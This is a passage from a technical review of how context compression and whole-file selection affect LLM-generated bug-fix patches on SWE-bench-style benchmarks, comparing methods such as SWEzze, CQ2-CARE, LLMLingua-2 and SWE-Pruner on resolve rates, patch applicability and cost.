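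The full starting context may itself fail, for instance because irrelevant code misleads the model, and there is no point in trimming a context that doesn't work. A genetic algorithm therefore searches for one that does. It represents each candidate as a string of ones and zeros, so 1011 keeps the first, third and fourth units and drops the second. The search goes as follows:

1. It starts with a group of candidates that favour high-priority units, such as one with only the files from the gold patch.
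2. It tests each candidate by having Qwen3-Coder-30B write several patches. The candidate is sufficient if at least half of them pass all the tests.
3. If every candidate fails, it ranks them by the total priority of their units and carries the top 20% over unchanged.
4. It creates new candidates by swapping whole files between existing ones and flipping a few digits at random. If a function is present, its file must be too.
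5. It repeats the process and stops at the first candidate that works.

Without the genetic search, the number of issues for which they obtained a minimal context fell by 52.7%.

#### Removing what the fix does not need

Delta debugging then shrinks the working context. This older technique cuts a failing input down to the part that causes the failure, and here it is used to find the code that makes a repair succeed. It tries deleting large groups of code first, then smaller ones when that fails.

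Suppose a calendar program shows events on the wrong day. The context has four functions: `get_timezone`, `write_log`, `to_local` and `send_email`. A correct patch has to call `get_timezone` and pass the result to `to_local`, so the model needs both functions in its input to succeed.

| Functions in the context | Repair works? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `get_timezone`, `write_log` | No | Try the other half |
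| `to_local`, `send_email` | No | Try each function alone |
| Each function alone (four checks) | No | Remove one function at a time |
| All except `get_timezone` | No | Put it back |
| All except `write_log` | Yes | Delete `write_log` |
| `get_timezone`, `send_email` | No | Put `to_local` back |
| `get_timezone`, `to_local` | Yes | Delete `send_email` |

The search can stop after these ten checks, because it already knows that neither remaining function is enough alone.

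A better order would have avoided most of the checks. Jia and colleagues sort the units from lowest to highest priority, which would probably put `write_log` and `send_email` in one half and the two useful functions in the other. The second check would then isolate the useful functions, and two more would confirm that both are necessary. They run the procedure three times, first on files, then on the functions in the remaining files, and then on the blocks in the remaining functions.

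This produced minimal contexts for 3,157 issues. Their starting contexts averaged 49.6 segments, the smallest pieces of code that SWEzze keeps or drops, of which only 4.15 were necessary. The necessary share was above 11% in contexts of up to 20 segments and below 2% in those with more than 200, so collecting more code mostly added irrelevant code. Class and type definitions that describe the program's data were necessary 39.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for general utility functions.

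The data leaves out more than two-thirds of the sampled issues, presumably including many that Qwen3-Coder-30B could not fix with any context. A minimal context also depends on what the model learned in training. If the model learned how a library function works, it can write the patch without seeing that function, so delta debugging will mark the function as unnecessary. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that another model might need different code.

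#### Training the ranking model

SWEzze is a version of Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, the same small model that SWE-Pruner builds on. Each training example has an issue, the fault's location, one segment of code and a label for whether the minimal context included that segment. Since 91.6% of the segments were unnecessary, a model that rejected every segment would usually be right. Jia and colleagues therefore penalized the model more for missing a necessary segment than for keeping an unnecessary one, and gave extra weight to informative kinds of code such as data definitions.

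SWEzze doesn't need the tests or the gold patch for a new bug. It scores every segment from 0 to 1 and adds the highest-scoring ones until it reaches the token budget or no remaining segment scores high enough. In experiments, this took an average of 6.1 seconds per issue, compared with 24.4 for LongCodeZip and less than one each for LLMLingua-2 and SWE-Pruner. Because SWEzze scores each segment separately, it can't directly recognise when two functions are useful only together, although the search that produced its training data could.

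### Selecting whole files

Yang and colleagues avoid altering code almost entirely. Their method, CQ2-CARE, asks the model that will write the patch to choose the files:

1. A program lists file paths from the repository, favouring those that share words with the issue.
2. The model reads the issue and the list, and names the files that must change. It does this twice, independently.
3. The program keeps the files that appear in both answers, leaving out tests and documentation. If the answers have no file in common, it uses a third answer.
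4. The model reads the chosen files and requests up to four searches, for example for a function's definition or the places that call it.
5. The program adds a short passage around each match, from no more than eight further files.

If one answer names `words.py` and `cli.py` and the other names `words.py` and `utils.py`, the context will contain all of `words.py`. A search for `first_word` might then add the few lines of `cli.py` that call it. With GPT-5.6, the average context had 1.7 whole files and passages from 6.0 others. Size limits cut a few very long files, but everything else appears exactly as it does in the repository.

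Asking twice helps mainly because it shortens the list. Precision, the share of named files that the gold patch changed, was 37% for a single answer and 71% when two answers had to agree. Cutting a single answer to the same number of files gave 70%. Recall stayed between 61% and 65% in all three cases, so each version missed more than a third of the files that needed changing, although the added passages may show parts of the missed files.

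### What each method can lose

| Method | Starts from | Unit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and dense retrieval | Whole repository | Chunks or files | Missing the file to edit |
| LLMLingua-2 | Assembled context | Tokens | Altering text that the patch must quote |
| LongLLMLingua | Assembled context | Documents, then tokens | Dropping the file to edit or altering its text |
| LongCodeZip | Assembled context | Functions, then blocks | Dropping code that the fix depends on |
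| SWE-Pruner | Command output | Lines | Dropping lines that the agent's question does not cover |
| SWEzze | Code around a known fault | Functions and blocks | Dropping needed code, or starting from the wrong location |
| CQ2-CARE | List of file paths | Whole files and short passages | Leaving out a file that needs changing |

Similarity search misses the file that needs editing when other files resemble the issue more closely. Yang and colleagues describe an issue in DVC, a data management tool. The issue consists of a script with the commands `dvc add` and `dvc diff`. BM25 filled the context with test files that use the same commands, and dense retrieval returned tests of the `diff` command. Neither method retrieved `dvc/repo/diff.py`, which contained the bug.

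Deleting individual tokens damages code the most. In a code-completion test, Wang and colleagues found that the original code was valid 98.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% after LongCodeZip and 0.3% after LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens. When SWE-Pruner cut lines from functions that a search had already selected, the share of valid code fell from 92.3% to 87.3%. Lines that are kept intact can still mislead a model if the lines between them are missing. If the model treats the lines on either side of a gap as adjacent, the unchanged lines that its patch quotes around an edit won't match the file.

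Code that a fix depends on is the hardest to keep during compression, because it may look unrelated to the issue. In one Matplotlib bug, the program miscalculated an image's resolution on Mac computers. The useful clue was the line that divides the resolution by the screen's pixel ratio, in a function for resizing windows. SWEzze kept that line, and the model used it to write a working patch. LongCodeZip kept other code, SWE-Pruner kept only one line of the function, and the model's patches failed in both cases. Jia and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their own method, but it shows why resemblance to the issue is an unreliable way to choose which code to keep.

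They also examined 30 bugs that GPT-5.2 fixed with the full context but not with a compressed one. Broken code structure explained 17 of the failures. In eight, the compressor did not distinguish the necessary code from similar code, such as another version of the same function. In the other five, the compressor kept code that misled the model.

A Django issue about adding a length limit to the username box of a login form illustrates this last problem. SWE-Pruner deleted most of the context but kept a function that checks whether a form field is hidden. The model added a similar check to its patch, which failed the tests. The model fixed the bug when it received no surrounding code.

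## What does compression do to patches when every method has the same token budget?

Twine is a program that Python developers use to upload their packages to PyPI. In 2025 a user reported that some of its error messages came out wrong. The cause was a missing letter. Python replaces a variable's name with its value inside a piece of text only if an `f` stands before the opening quotation mark:

```
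f"Cannot read {filename}"   displays   Cannot read demo.zip
"Cannot read {filename}"    displays   Cannot read {filename}
```

The developers' fix edits one file, `twine/sdist.py`, and Twine's *Changelog* lists it under version 6.2.0. Debian's *test_sdist.py*, a copy of the project's test file from that release, has two tests that require an error message to end with an archive's name, such as `test-1.2.3.tar.gz`. Without the `f` prefix on the string, the message would end with the variable's name in braces, and the tests would fail.

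In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang and colleagues gave a model this issue with three different contexts, all held to the same token budget:

- BM25 filled the budget with the project's issue templates, the forms that users complete to report a bug, because they share the report's wording. The model never saw `sdist.py`, and its patch guessed at lines it had not read.
- LLMLingua-2 kept `sdist.py` but deleted quotation marks and `f` prefixes, including one that the real file has on line 23. The compressed text now showed the reported fault where the real file didn't have it. The model's patch tried to replace a line that does not exist, and the grader could not apply it.
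- CQ2-CARE, the whole-file selector described above, supplied the file unchanged, and the model wrote a correct patch.

Yang and colleagues picked this example for illustration, and only four of their 300 issues fit the pattern. Over the full set, whole files still led to more fixes than any standard compressor or retriever they tried. With one of their two models, most of the drop in fixes from deleting tokens came from patches that could not be applied.

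### Giving every method the same budget

A context method that keeps more text has an advantage. To compare methods fairly, Yang and colleagues set a separate token budget for each issue and made every method work within it.

They took their issues from Nebius' *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, the continually updated version of SWE-rebench, with 860 Python tasks. They drew 340 at random, no more than one from any repository, and discarded 12 because the gold patch failed the tests or an empty patch passed them. The first 300 of the remaining 328 became the test set. Users had opened these issues between January 2025 and May 2026.

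For each issue, the experiment ran as follows:

1. CQ2-CARE built its context. The length of that context became the budget for the issue.
2. Every other method built a context of about the same length. Retrievers searched the whole repository. Compressors started from a longer context, which contained the files that the model had named in a single answer, and cut it to within 2% of the budget where their settings allowed.
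3. GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 read the issue and one context, then wrote one patch as a unified diff, without tools or a second attempt.
4. A program corrected the line counts in the patch's headers. It also moved an edit to the right place if the lines that the patch quoted matched exactly one place in the file.
5. The grader applied the patch and ran the issue's tests.

Step 4 prevents wrong line counts from making a sensible repair fail, which could happen in the 64,000-token experiment by Raju and colleagues. When a patch to an existing file fails to apply here, it is usually because the lines it quotes aren't in that file.

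The grading in step 5 replaced a rule that had misled Yang and colleagues. Before the study, they counted an issue as resolved if the repository's own test command finished without an error. When they checked six issues, an empty patch passed on four under that rule and on none under the benchmark's official grading.

Budgets averaged 13,800 tokens for GPT-5.6 and 27,100 for Claude, which named more files. The three general compressors missed the 2% window on between a quarter and a third of GPT-5.6's issues, nearly always by using too few tokens. The selector's lead was the same or larger on the issues where the compressors hit the window, so their shortfall on the others probably doesn't explain it.

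### Measuring what a context keeps

A context can fail by leaving out the file that needs editing or by altering its text. Two formulas separate these failures. Let *F*\* be the set of existing files that the gold patch changes, and let *F*ₘ be the files that appear in context *m*. The gold-file recall is

$$\rho(m) = \frac{|F^{\star} \cap F_m|}{|F^{\star}|}$$

and the share of verbatim lines is

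$$\varepsilon(m) = \frac{\text{number of lines in } m \text{ that match a line of their source file exactly}}{\text{number of lines in } m}$$

The second formula ignores blank lines and trailing spaces. The first requires the gold patch, so the researchers computed its value afterwards and never showed it to a model.

Suppose that a gold patch changes `words.py` and `cli.py`, and that a context contains only this shortened version of `first_word`:

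```
def first_word(text):
    (2 lines omitted)
    return text.split()[0]
```

The context includes one of the two files, so its gold-file recall is 1/2. Two of its three lines match the repository and the third is an omission marker, so its share of verbatim lines is 2/3. The version from the previous section, which had tokens deleted, has the same recall, but none of its five lines matches the repository exactly, so its share is zero.

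Gold-file recall is a lenient measure because a file counts as present if any passage from it appears, even if that passage is hundreds of lines from the bug.

### Resolve rates at equal length

The first four columns of figures are for GPT-5.6 and the last two for Claude Opus 5. SweRank is a retriever trained to find the functions an issue concerns, and it supplies whole functions.

| Context | Gold-file recall | Verbatim lines | Patches that apply | Resolved | Claude: apply | Claude: resolved |
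|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ2-CARE (whole files) | 79.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 43.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 78.3% | 17.5% | 70.7% | 30.0% | 80.7% | 40.3% |
| LongLLMLingua | 63.7% | 67.1% | 84.0% | 35.0% | 63.0% | 29.0% |
| LongCodeZip | 72.2% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 37.3% | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| SWE-Pruner | 77.4% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 41.7% | 73.7% | 39.3% |
| SweRank | 71.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 43.0% | 89.3% | 45.0% |
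| BM25, whole files | 49.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 34.3% | 80.7% | 34.0% |
| BM25, chunks | 58.3% | 100% | 86.7% | 29.0% | 82.3% | 34.0% |
| Dense retrieval, chunks | 57.9% | 100% | 78.3% | 22.7% | 86.7% | 33.7% |
| Gold files (upper bound) | 97.0% | 100% | 97.7% | 49.3% | 83.0% | 46.3% |
| No source code (lower bound) | 0% | – | 42.0% | 8.7% | 81.0% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.6 resolved 8.7% of the issues with no code (the lower bound) and 49.3% with the gold files (the upper bound), so the right code added 40.6 points. Whole-file selection gained 35.0 of those points, LLMLingua-2 gained 21.3 and dense retrieval gained only 14.0.

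A model can fix a bug without seeing any code if the issue spells out the change or if the model memorised the fix. Memorisation should be more common for older issues, but the fix rate without source code was 10% for the oldest third of issues and 8% for each of the other two thirds. That difference is too small to suggest that memorised fixes matter much here.

The gold files don't set an upper limit on performance either, since Claude did marginally better with the selector's files. A fix can depend on code that the gold patch doesn't change, and CQ2-CARE's short search passages sometimes include that code. Those passages seem to have added about three points for GPT-5.6, although the gain could be due to chance.

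The selector's lead over the three general compressors and the three untrained retrievers was statistically significant with both models, though the lead over LLMLingua-2 with Claude only narrowly reached significance. The two methods trained for fixing issues came closer. SweRank was within two points of the selector with both models, which chance could explain. Chance could also explain SWE-Pruner's two-point deficit with GPT-5.6, but probably not its 7.3-point deficit with Claude.

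The number of files the selector keeps matters more than how it chooses them. When a single answer was cut to the same number of files, GPT-5.6 resolved 42.7% of the issues and Claude resolved 48.3%, so requiring two answers to agree brought no measurable improvement.

Comparing each compressor with the longer context it started from, rather than with the selector, shows directly how compression affects the resolution rate. GPT-5.6 resolved 46.3% of the issues with the longer context, which averaged 20,100 tokens, and LLMLingua-2's deletions lowered that rate by 16.3 points. Claude resolved 43.0% with its longer context, which averaged 37,000 tokens, and the same compressor lowered that rate by only 2.7 points.

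With GPT-5.6, the selector also did about 2.7 points worse than the uncompressed context, but it used roughly a third fewer tokens and cost $0.151 per issue instead of $0.199. The general compressors cost $0.168 to $0.177 because they had to build the long context before cutting it, and two of them also needed more than half a minute of GPU time per issue.

### How retrieval loses the file

Retrieved code is always exact, so its low scores must have another cause. Yang and colleagues checked where each context's lines came from. About half of the selector's lines came from files that the gold patch changes, compared with 21% for BM25 chunks and 17% for dense chunks. More than a quarter of the lines in BM25 chunks came from non-Python files, such as documentation, and almost a third of those in dense chunks came from tests.

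Each of the three untrained retrievers left out every file that needed editing on 26% to 29% of the issues, compared with 3.4% for the selector. A model that doesn't have the file it must edit has to invent the lines its patch quotes, which explains why only 78.3% of the patches produced with dense retrieval applied, even though the text it supplied was exact.

Whole-file BM25 had lower gold-file recall than BM25 with chunks, but its resolve rate with GPT-5.6 was five points higher. The recall measure is generous to chunks because it gives full credit for any chunk from the right file, even one that leaves out the faulty function, while the whole file is bound to contain that function.

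With GPT-5.6, SweRank resolved nearly as many issues as the selector, even though its contexts contained every line that the gold patch changes on only 39% of issues, compared with 70% for the selector. Before generating any SweRank patches, Yang and colleagues predicted its scores using a statistical model fitted to their main results. The predictions were 5.3 points too low for GPT-5.6 and 7.5 too low for Claude. The lines that SweRank leaves out are often imports, constants and class attributes, which sit outside functions. Presumably a model can add an import without seeing the existing ones, so omitting those lines does less harm than omitting part of the faulty function.

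### Altering the text without changing the files

LLMLingua-2 kept the right files about as often as the selector did, but the two contexts differed in other ways because the compressor had started from a longer list of files. Yang and colleagues therefore deleted 20% of the tokens in every line of the selector's contexts, without changing which files were included. In a second test, they gave the compressors better input: every file named in either of the selector's two answers, plus the search passages. GPT-5.6 then wrote patches for all 300 issues.

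| Context | Verbatim lines | Patches that apply | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector's context, intact | 100% | 98.0% | 43.7% |
| The same, with a second patch for each issue | 100% | 98.0% | 43.7% |
| The same, with 20% of each line's tokens deleted | 0.3% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| Candidate files cut by LongCodeZip | 98.3% | 95.7% | 44.7% |
| Candidate files cut by LLMLingua-2, in whole lines | 100% | 89.7% | 40.7% |
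| Candidate files cut by LLMLingua-2, in tokens | 41.2% | 80.0% | 36.3% |

Deleting a fifth of the tokens lowered patch applicability by 19.3 points and the resolve rate by 9.7 points. Asking for a second patch from the intact contexts left the overall rate unchanged, so random variation is unlikely to explain the drops. This is the study's clearest evidence that altering the text is enough by itself to make patches worse.

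Altering a minority of lines is enough to stop some patches from applying. On a subset of 100 issues, deleting tokens from a quarter of the lines lowered the share of patches that applied from 98% to 85%, and deleting them from every line lowered it to 80%. Resolve rates varied without a clear trend, which is unsurprising with so few issues.

LongCodeZip, which removes whole functions and blocks, did as well as the selector once it started from the same candidate files. In 123 of the 300 issues, those files already fit the token budget, which could have hidden a loss from compression. On the 177 issues that needed cutting, LongCodeZip was still 0.6 points ahead of the selector, while LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens, was 13.0 points behind.

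LongCodeZip's poorer result in the main comparison therefore came from dropping the wrong files. Cutting the longer context in that comparison lowered its gold-file recall from 78.3% to 72.2%, whereas cutting the better candidates lowered it only from 79.9% to 78.3%. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the candidate files well, then cutting whole lines if anything must be cut.

Results from LLMLingua-2 support the second half of that rule. The compressor can average its token scores over each line and keep or delete the line as a unit. On the 100-issue subset, this raised the resolve rate from 28% to 36%, although the token scores were the same.

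### When a patch that cannot be applied counts as a failed repair

Software that applies patches is strict about the text around an edit. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), `git apply` rejected a model's patch for a security flaw in BookWyrm, a social network for readers, because the patch included one blank line that the real file didn't have. A model working from text with deleted tokens will make worse mistakes, because it copies the damaged text into its patch.

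GPT-5.6 resolved 131 of the 300 issues with the selector's context and 90 with LLMLingua-2's, a gap of 41 issues, or 13.7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report that it resolved 48 issues only with the selector's context and 7 only with LLMLingua-2's.

| | LLMLingua-2 resolved | LLMLingua-2 did not resolve |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector resolved** | 83 | 48 |
| **Selector did not resolve** | 7 | 162 |

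For 28 of the 48 issues, the patch written from context compressed by LLMLingua-2 did not apply. The tests never ran on those patches, so we don't know whether the model had understood the bug. The other 20 patches applied but failed the tests. Some of those failures will be due to chance, since rerunning GPT-5.6 with the same context changed 9% to 10% of its outcomes.

If all 28 patches had applied and passed, LLMLingua-2 would have resolved 118 issues, or 39.3%, and the gap would have shrunk from 13.7 points to 4.3. This is the best case for those 28 issues, because some of the patches must also have been wrong.

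Another way to divide the gap is to write the resolve rate as a product:

$$\text{resolve rate} = \text{patch applicability} \times \text{share of applied patches that pass}$$

The selector's patches applied on 98.0% of the issues, and 44.6% of those patches passed, so it resolved 98.0% × 44.6% = 43.7% of the issues. LLMLingua-2 resolved 70.7% × 42.5% = 30.0%. Among patches that applied, the pass rates differ by 2.1 points. If LLMLingua-2's patches had applied as often as the selector's and passed at the same rate as before, it would have resolved 98.0% × 42.5% = 41.7% of the issues. This estimate is probably too high, because the issues on which its patches failed to apply may have been harder than the rest.

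Both calculations suggest that more than half of GPT-5.6's drop from 43.7% to 30.0% under compression came from the model being unable to quote code it had never seen in its original form. The full drop therefore probably overstates how much compression hurt the model's ability to work out repairs.

A regression across all of GPT-5.6's contexts supports the same conclusion. For a given issue, going from no verbatim lines to all verbatim lines was associated with a 14.6-point increase in the chance of a fix, but only a 4.3-point increase after controlling for whether the patch applied. The same control reduced the effect of gold-file recall only from 27.3 to 21.3 points, since a model that lacks the right file has trouble with the repair itself.

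Compression also harms search-and-replace edits, which have to quote existing code just as unified diffs do. GPT-5.6 wrote edits in this format for the 100-issue subset. With LLMLingua-2's context, 45 issues had at least one quotation that did not match any single place in the real file, compared with 16 for LongCodeZip and 4 for the selector. LLMLingua-2 was still 15 points behind the selector.

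#### Claude fails differently

The same explanation doesn't work for Claude, where most of the loss appears to lie in the repairs themselves. Only 8.2% of the lines in its LLMLingua-2 contexts were exact, yet 80.7% of its patches applied, against 83.3% with the selector. Of the patches that applied, 50.0% passed the tests with LLMLingua-2 and 56.0% with the selector. Raising LLMLingua-2's applicability to the selector's level would add little more than one point to its resolve rate and leave about five points of the 6.3-point gap.

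Yang and colleagues could not explain why Claude's patches were less sensitive to altered text, or why they applied less often than GPT-5.6's when the files were intact. In the no-source condition, Claude's patches applied on 81.0% of the issues but resolved only 13.0%. A patch that only creates a new file will apply whatever the rest of the repository contains, so a high applicability rate does not necessarily reflect knowledge of the code.

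Claude also failed in another way with LongLLMLingua. The grader could not read 36 of its 300 answers as patches. Of those, 31 were empty or contained only a placeholder such as an ellipsis, apparently because Claude was imitating the broken text it had just read. GPT-5.6 never did this with the same compressor.

#### A compressor that mostly copies exact lines

A separate experiment found the same problem in a milder form. In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) trained a compressor on the records of coding agents to select lines of code and copy them unchanged. For each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the gold files, either whole or cut to an average of 28% of their length, and wrote one patch.

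It resolved 122 tasks with the whole files and 109 with the compressed ones. Thirty tasks were solved only without compression and 17 only with it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Sixteen patches failed to apply with compression, compared with five without it, even though a recovery program had first tried to match each patch to the real source.

If the 11 extra patches had applied and passed as often as the others, they would have added about four fixes, or roughly a third of the loss. Shi and Chen still count patches that don't apply as failures, and choose not to report the higher rate that excludes them. That is the right choice for a score, because a user can't merge such a patch, but explaining the score requires both rates.

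### What one patch per issue leaves out

*Skip the Compressor* took its token budget from its own method. To test whether this decided the outcome, Yang and colleagues ran the compressors and BM25 on 100 issues at 25%, 50% and 75% of the uncompressed length. LongCodeZip scored at most 37% and LLMLingua-2 at most 32%. Versions of the selector that kept more or fewer files scored between 41% and 44%, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on that one budget.

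Other choices in the study also call for some caution. All the issues come from Python projects in one benchmark. Yang and colleagues added SWE-Pruner, SweRank and whole-file BM25, and designed the controlled tests, after seeing the main results. SweRank may have been trained on other changes from the same repositories, and the researchers had seen some of those repositories while developing their selector.

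Small differences in the table are unreliable because most scores rest on one patch per issue. When the researchers collected a second patch, between 8.7% and 18.9% of outcomes changed, depending on the model and context. The upper figure is about 57 of the 300 issues. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in an overall rate, but with Claude, the selector leads LLMLingua-2 by only 19 issues, and another run could easily shrink that lead. The 41-issue gap with GPT-5.6 is much more reliable because it remained when the researchers averaged two patches per issue.

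The experiment also had no agent loop. An agent that tries to replace a line that doesn't exist gets an error message and can then open the real file and try again, so it might have fixed many of the 28 patches that never reached the tests. It would have a harder time noticing an altered line that it reads but doesn't try to edit.

Experiments with agents suggest that the compression method still matters when a model can look things up again. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shortened the histories of agents working on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran each task three times. With a Qwen model, the resolve rate changed by between −11.0 and +0.7 points. Emptying old tool outputs used 57% of the usual tokens and mostly matched the results with the full history. Summarising the history used 59% and caused the 11-point loss.

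Agents also do extra work to recover text lost in compression, and the resolve rate doesn't measure that work. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, cut the history of agents in a simulated planning task to a fifth of its length. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the tasks with the full history and 85% with the shortened one, not a significant difference, but its average number of requests for information rose from 21 to 64. The same cut caused no such rise in a second environment, where the agent could directly observe what it needed. Neither environment involved repairing code, so it is still unknown how often a coding agent would have to reopen files after this kind of compression.

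## When does shortening the context fix more bugs?

Shortening the context has led to more fixes mainly when the model had an exact copy of the code it had to edit and the compressor removed only other code. When the compressor cut into the code to be edited, models that couldn't see the original usually fixed fewer bugs. Agents that could reopen files fixed about as many bugs as they did with the full context, at lower cost.

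### Compressing only the supporting code

The clearest gains come from SWEzze, the small model that Jia and colleagues trained to predict which code a fix needs. They tested it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the Agentless pipeline first found the suspected fault and collected related code from the repository. Jia and colleagues kept the places to edit separate and compressed only the related code, which they call the supporting context. A model then wrote a patch from the issue, the fault location and the compressed supporting context.

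They report that SWEzze improved resolve rates by 5.0% to 9.2%. Those figures are relative. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 239 tasks with all the supporting code and 261 with SWEzze's selection, a gain of 22 tasks:

22 / 239 = 9.2% more fixes, but 22 / 500 = 4.4 percentage points

The other two models also gained, Qwen3-Coder-Next by 2.0 points and GPT-5.2 by 4.6. Each table cell gives the resolve rate and how many times shorter the supporting code became.

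| Supporting code | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 47.8% | 40.0% | 53.2% |
| None | 46.2% | 38.6% | 52.4% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 49.0%, 3.0× | 38.6%, 2.8× | 54.4%, 2.9× |
| LongCodeZip | 47.6%, 5.0× | 39.8%, 7.4× | 56.8%, 7.7× |
| SWE-Pruner | 46.6%, 4.1× | 38.4%, 49.8× | 54.0%, 22.4× |
| SWEzze | 52.2%, 6.0× | 42.0%, 6.0× | 57.8%, 6.6× |

SWEzze had the highest resolve rate with every model. It resolved 16 more tasks than the best rival compressor with DeepSeek, 11 more with Qwen and 5 more with GPT-5.2. It also cut the tokens that each model read and wrote during the repair step by 51.8% to 71.3%. For GPT-5.2, the average fell from 17,408 tokens to 4,992.

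All the supporting code together added only four to eight tasks over the "None" row, so a compressor could delete nearly all of it without doing much harm. SWEzze's selection, however, added 17 to 30 tasks. Jia and colleagues conclude that the full context contained useful code, but that irrelevant code around it distracted the models. Qwen's results fit this explanation. Qwen gained the least from compression, and its uncompressed supporting context was only half as long as the other models', at about 7,800 tokens.

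The benefit also seems to carry over between models. Jia and colleagues built SWEzze's training data by checking which code Qwen3-Coder-30B needed, and the three models in the table are all different from that one.

### Filtering what an agent reads

SWE-Pruner barely helped the models in that experiment, but Wang and colleagues designed it to filter the output of an agent's commands. They tested it in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 Verified tasks.

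| Model | SWE-Pruner | Steps | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 51.0 | 911,000 | $0.504 | 353 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 41.7 | 701,000 | $0.369 | 351 |
| GLM-4.6 | Off | 49.3 | 791,000 | $0.055 | 277 |
| GLM-4.6 | On | 36.6 | 488,000 | $0.035 | 274 |

The paper is inconsistent about the effect on repairs. These counts show a loss of two or three tasks, but its conclusion describes gains of 1.2 to 1.4 points, or six to seven tasks. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The cost savings are much larger, at 27% for Claude and 36% for GLM.

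An agent can avoid most of the harm from a bad filter, because repeating a command without a question attached returns the full text.

Filtering helped most on a Django task in which a function failed to copy part of a database query. Without the filter, the agent kept reading files until it reached its limit, after 164 steps and seven million tokens. With the filter, it solved the task in 56 steps and 1.2 million tokens. Wang and colleagues chose this case to show the filter at its best. On another Django task, the agent succeeded with and without the filter, which saved only 6% of the tokens.

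The filtered agent may take fewer steps partly because of its instructions rather than the filter. Before it edits the code, it receives the instruction "you have only one chance, no tests, no retry". In both Django cases, the filtered agent ran no programs, while the unfiltered one did. An agent that skips testing will finish sooner whatever it reads. Giving the unfiltered agent the same instruction would separate the two effects.

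SWE-Pruner does not always reduce the number of steps an agent takes. When GLM-4.6 answered questions about three repositories instead of fixing bugs, it took 29% to 41% more steps with the filter because it explored more files before answering. It still used fewer tokens overall.

Wang and colleagues also compared five compression methods on 50 Verified tasks. The agent solved 31 tasks without compression and 32 with SWE-Pruner. It solved 28 when a model summarised the files, 27 each with LLMLingua-2 and LongCodeZip, and 25 when a similarity search chose the code. With so few tasks, only the larger losses are informative.

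#### Storing the original text for later

*ContextSniper* (Luk, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It keeps an index of the repository outside the agent's context. When the agent searches, it receives short excerpts with their file names and line numbers. When the agent runs a command with long output, the system removes what looks irrelevant, stores the original and leaves a marker so that the agent can request more.

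They ran two agents on 50 tasks each, with and without ContextSniper.

| | OpenClaw on SWE-bench Lite | OpenCode on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without ContextSniper | 13 | 30 |
| Solved with ContextSniper | 12 | 29 |
| Change in tokens | −51.5% | −40.0% |
| Change in cost | −36.4% | −19.0% |

The token savings look solid, since ContextSniper used fewer tokens on 45 of the 50 Lite tasks. It used more on the other five. Some of these were short tasks that needed little searching anyway. In one from pytest, the unaided agent finished in five actions, while the agent with ContextSniper took nine and used twice the tokens. The largest increase came in a task from Seaborn, a charting library, where ContextSniper's excerpts apparently did not show clearly where the fault was. The agent made six searches and used two and a half times as many tokens as the unaided agent.

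The repair results are much weaker evidence. On Lite, the grading software failed on 24 of the patches written without ContextSniper and 17 of those written with it. Of the patches it graded, 13 of 26 (50%) passed without ContextSniper and 12 of 33 (36%) passed with it. If the ungraded patches would have passed at similar rates, ContextSniper made repair considerably less successful despite the "comparable" resolve rates, but nobody can tell whether those patches would have.

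The Pro result has a different problem, because Luk and colleagues reran some tasks with ContextSniper and replaced two of the original runs with new ones that solved their task. They did not replace any runs in the other group. Without the replacements, ContextSniper's score would have been 27 or 28. They disclose this and claim only an improvement in efficiency, which their data supports.

### Tasks that do not require exact text

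Compression looks better on some tasks where the model doesn't have to quote existing code. Wang and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on LongCodeBench's multiple-choice questions. It answered 54.1% correctly with the full context and 59.5% after SWE-Pruner cut the context to a fourteenth of its length. On a code-completion test, where small details matter more, every compressor they tried lowered the score.

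Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks*, reported that compression could improve code completion too. They used 100 Python and 100 Java examples and compared three ways to shorten a repository's code:

- deleting tokens, with LLMLingua and its two successors;
- turning the code into a picture for a model that can read images;
- turning it into learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model reads in place of the original tokens.

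In the completion task, the model fills in missing code, and in the generation task, it writes a whole function from a description. Feng and colleagues measured how closely each answer matched the real code, without running it. One of their measures was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences two texts share. The table gives BLEU scores for Python with seven-billion-parameter models, at about fourfold compression. The picture method needs a different model, so it has its own baselines.

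| Repository code | Completion | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 6.1 |
| Full text | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Learned vectors (four versions) | 37.2 to 41.3 | 12.2 to 13.6 |
| Deleted tokens (three methods) | 29.7 to 30.3 | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| None (image model) | 20.3 | 4.2 |
| Full text (image model) | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Picture (image model) | 24.1 | 4.5 |

The best completion score with vectors is 28.3% higher than the score with the full text. Feng and colleagues argue that the vectors filter out irrelevant code. But they trained the vector compressor on more than 10,000 examples from the same benchmark, while the model that read the full text had no such training. The compressor may therefore have learned what good answers look like there.

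As compression rose from 4 to 128 times, the vectors lost most of their detail, and the similarity between the original code and a model's reconstruction of it fell from 92% to 41%. Yet task scores hardly changed, and many stayed above the score with the full text. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come from the repository's code, since losing so much of it should then have lowered the scores. Training the same compressor without any repository code would show how much of the gain comes from the training itself.

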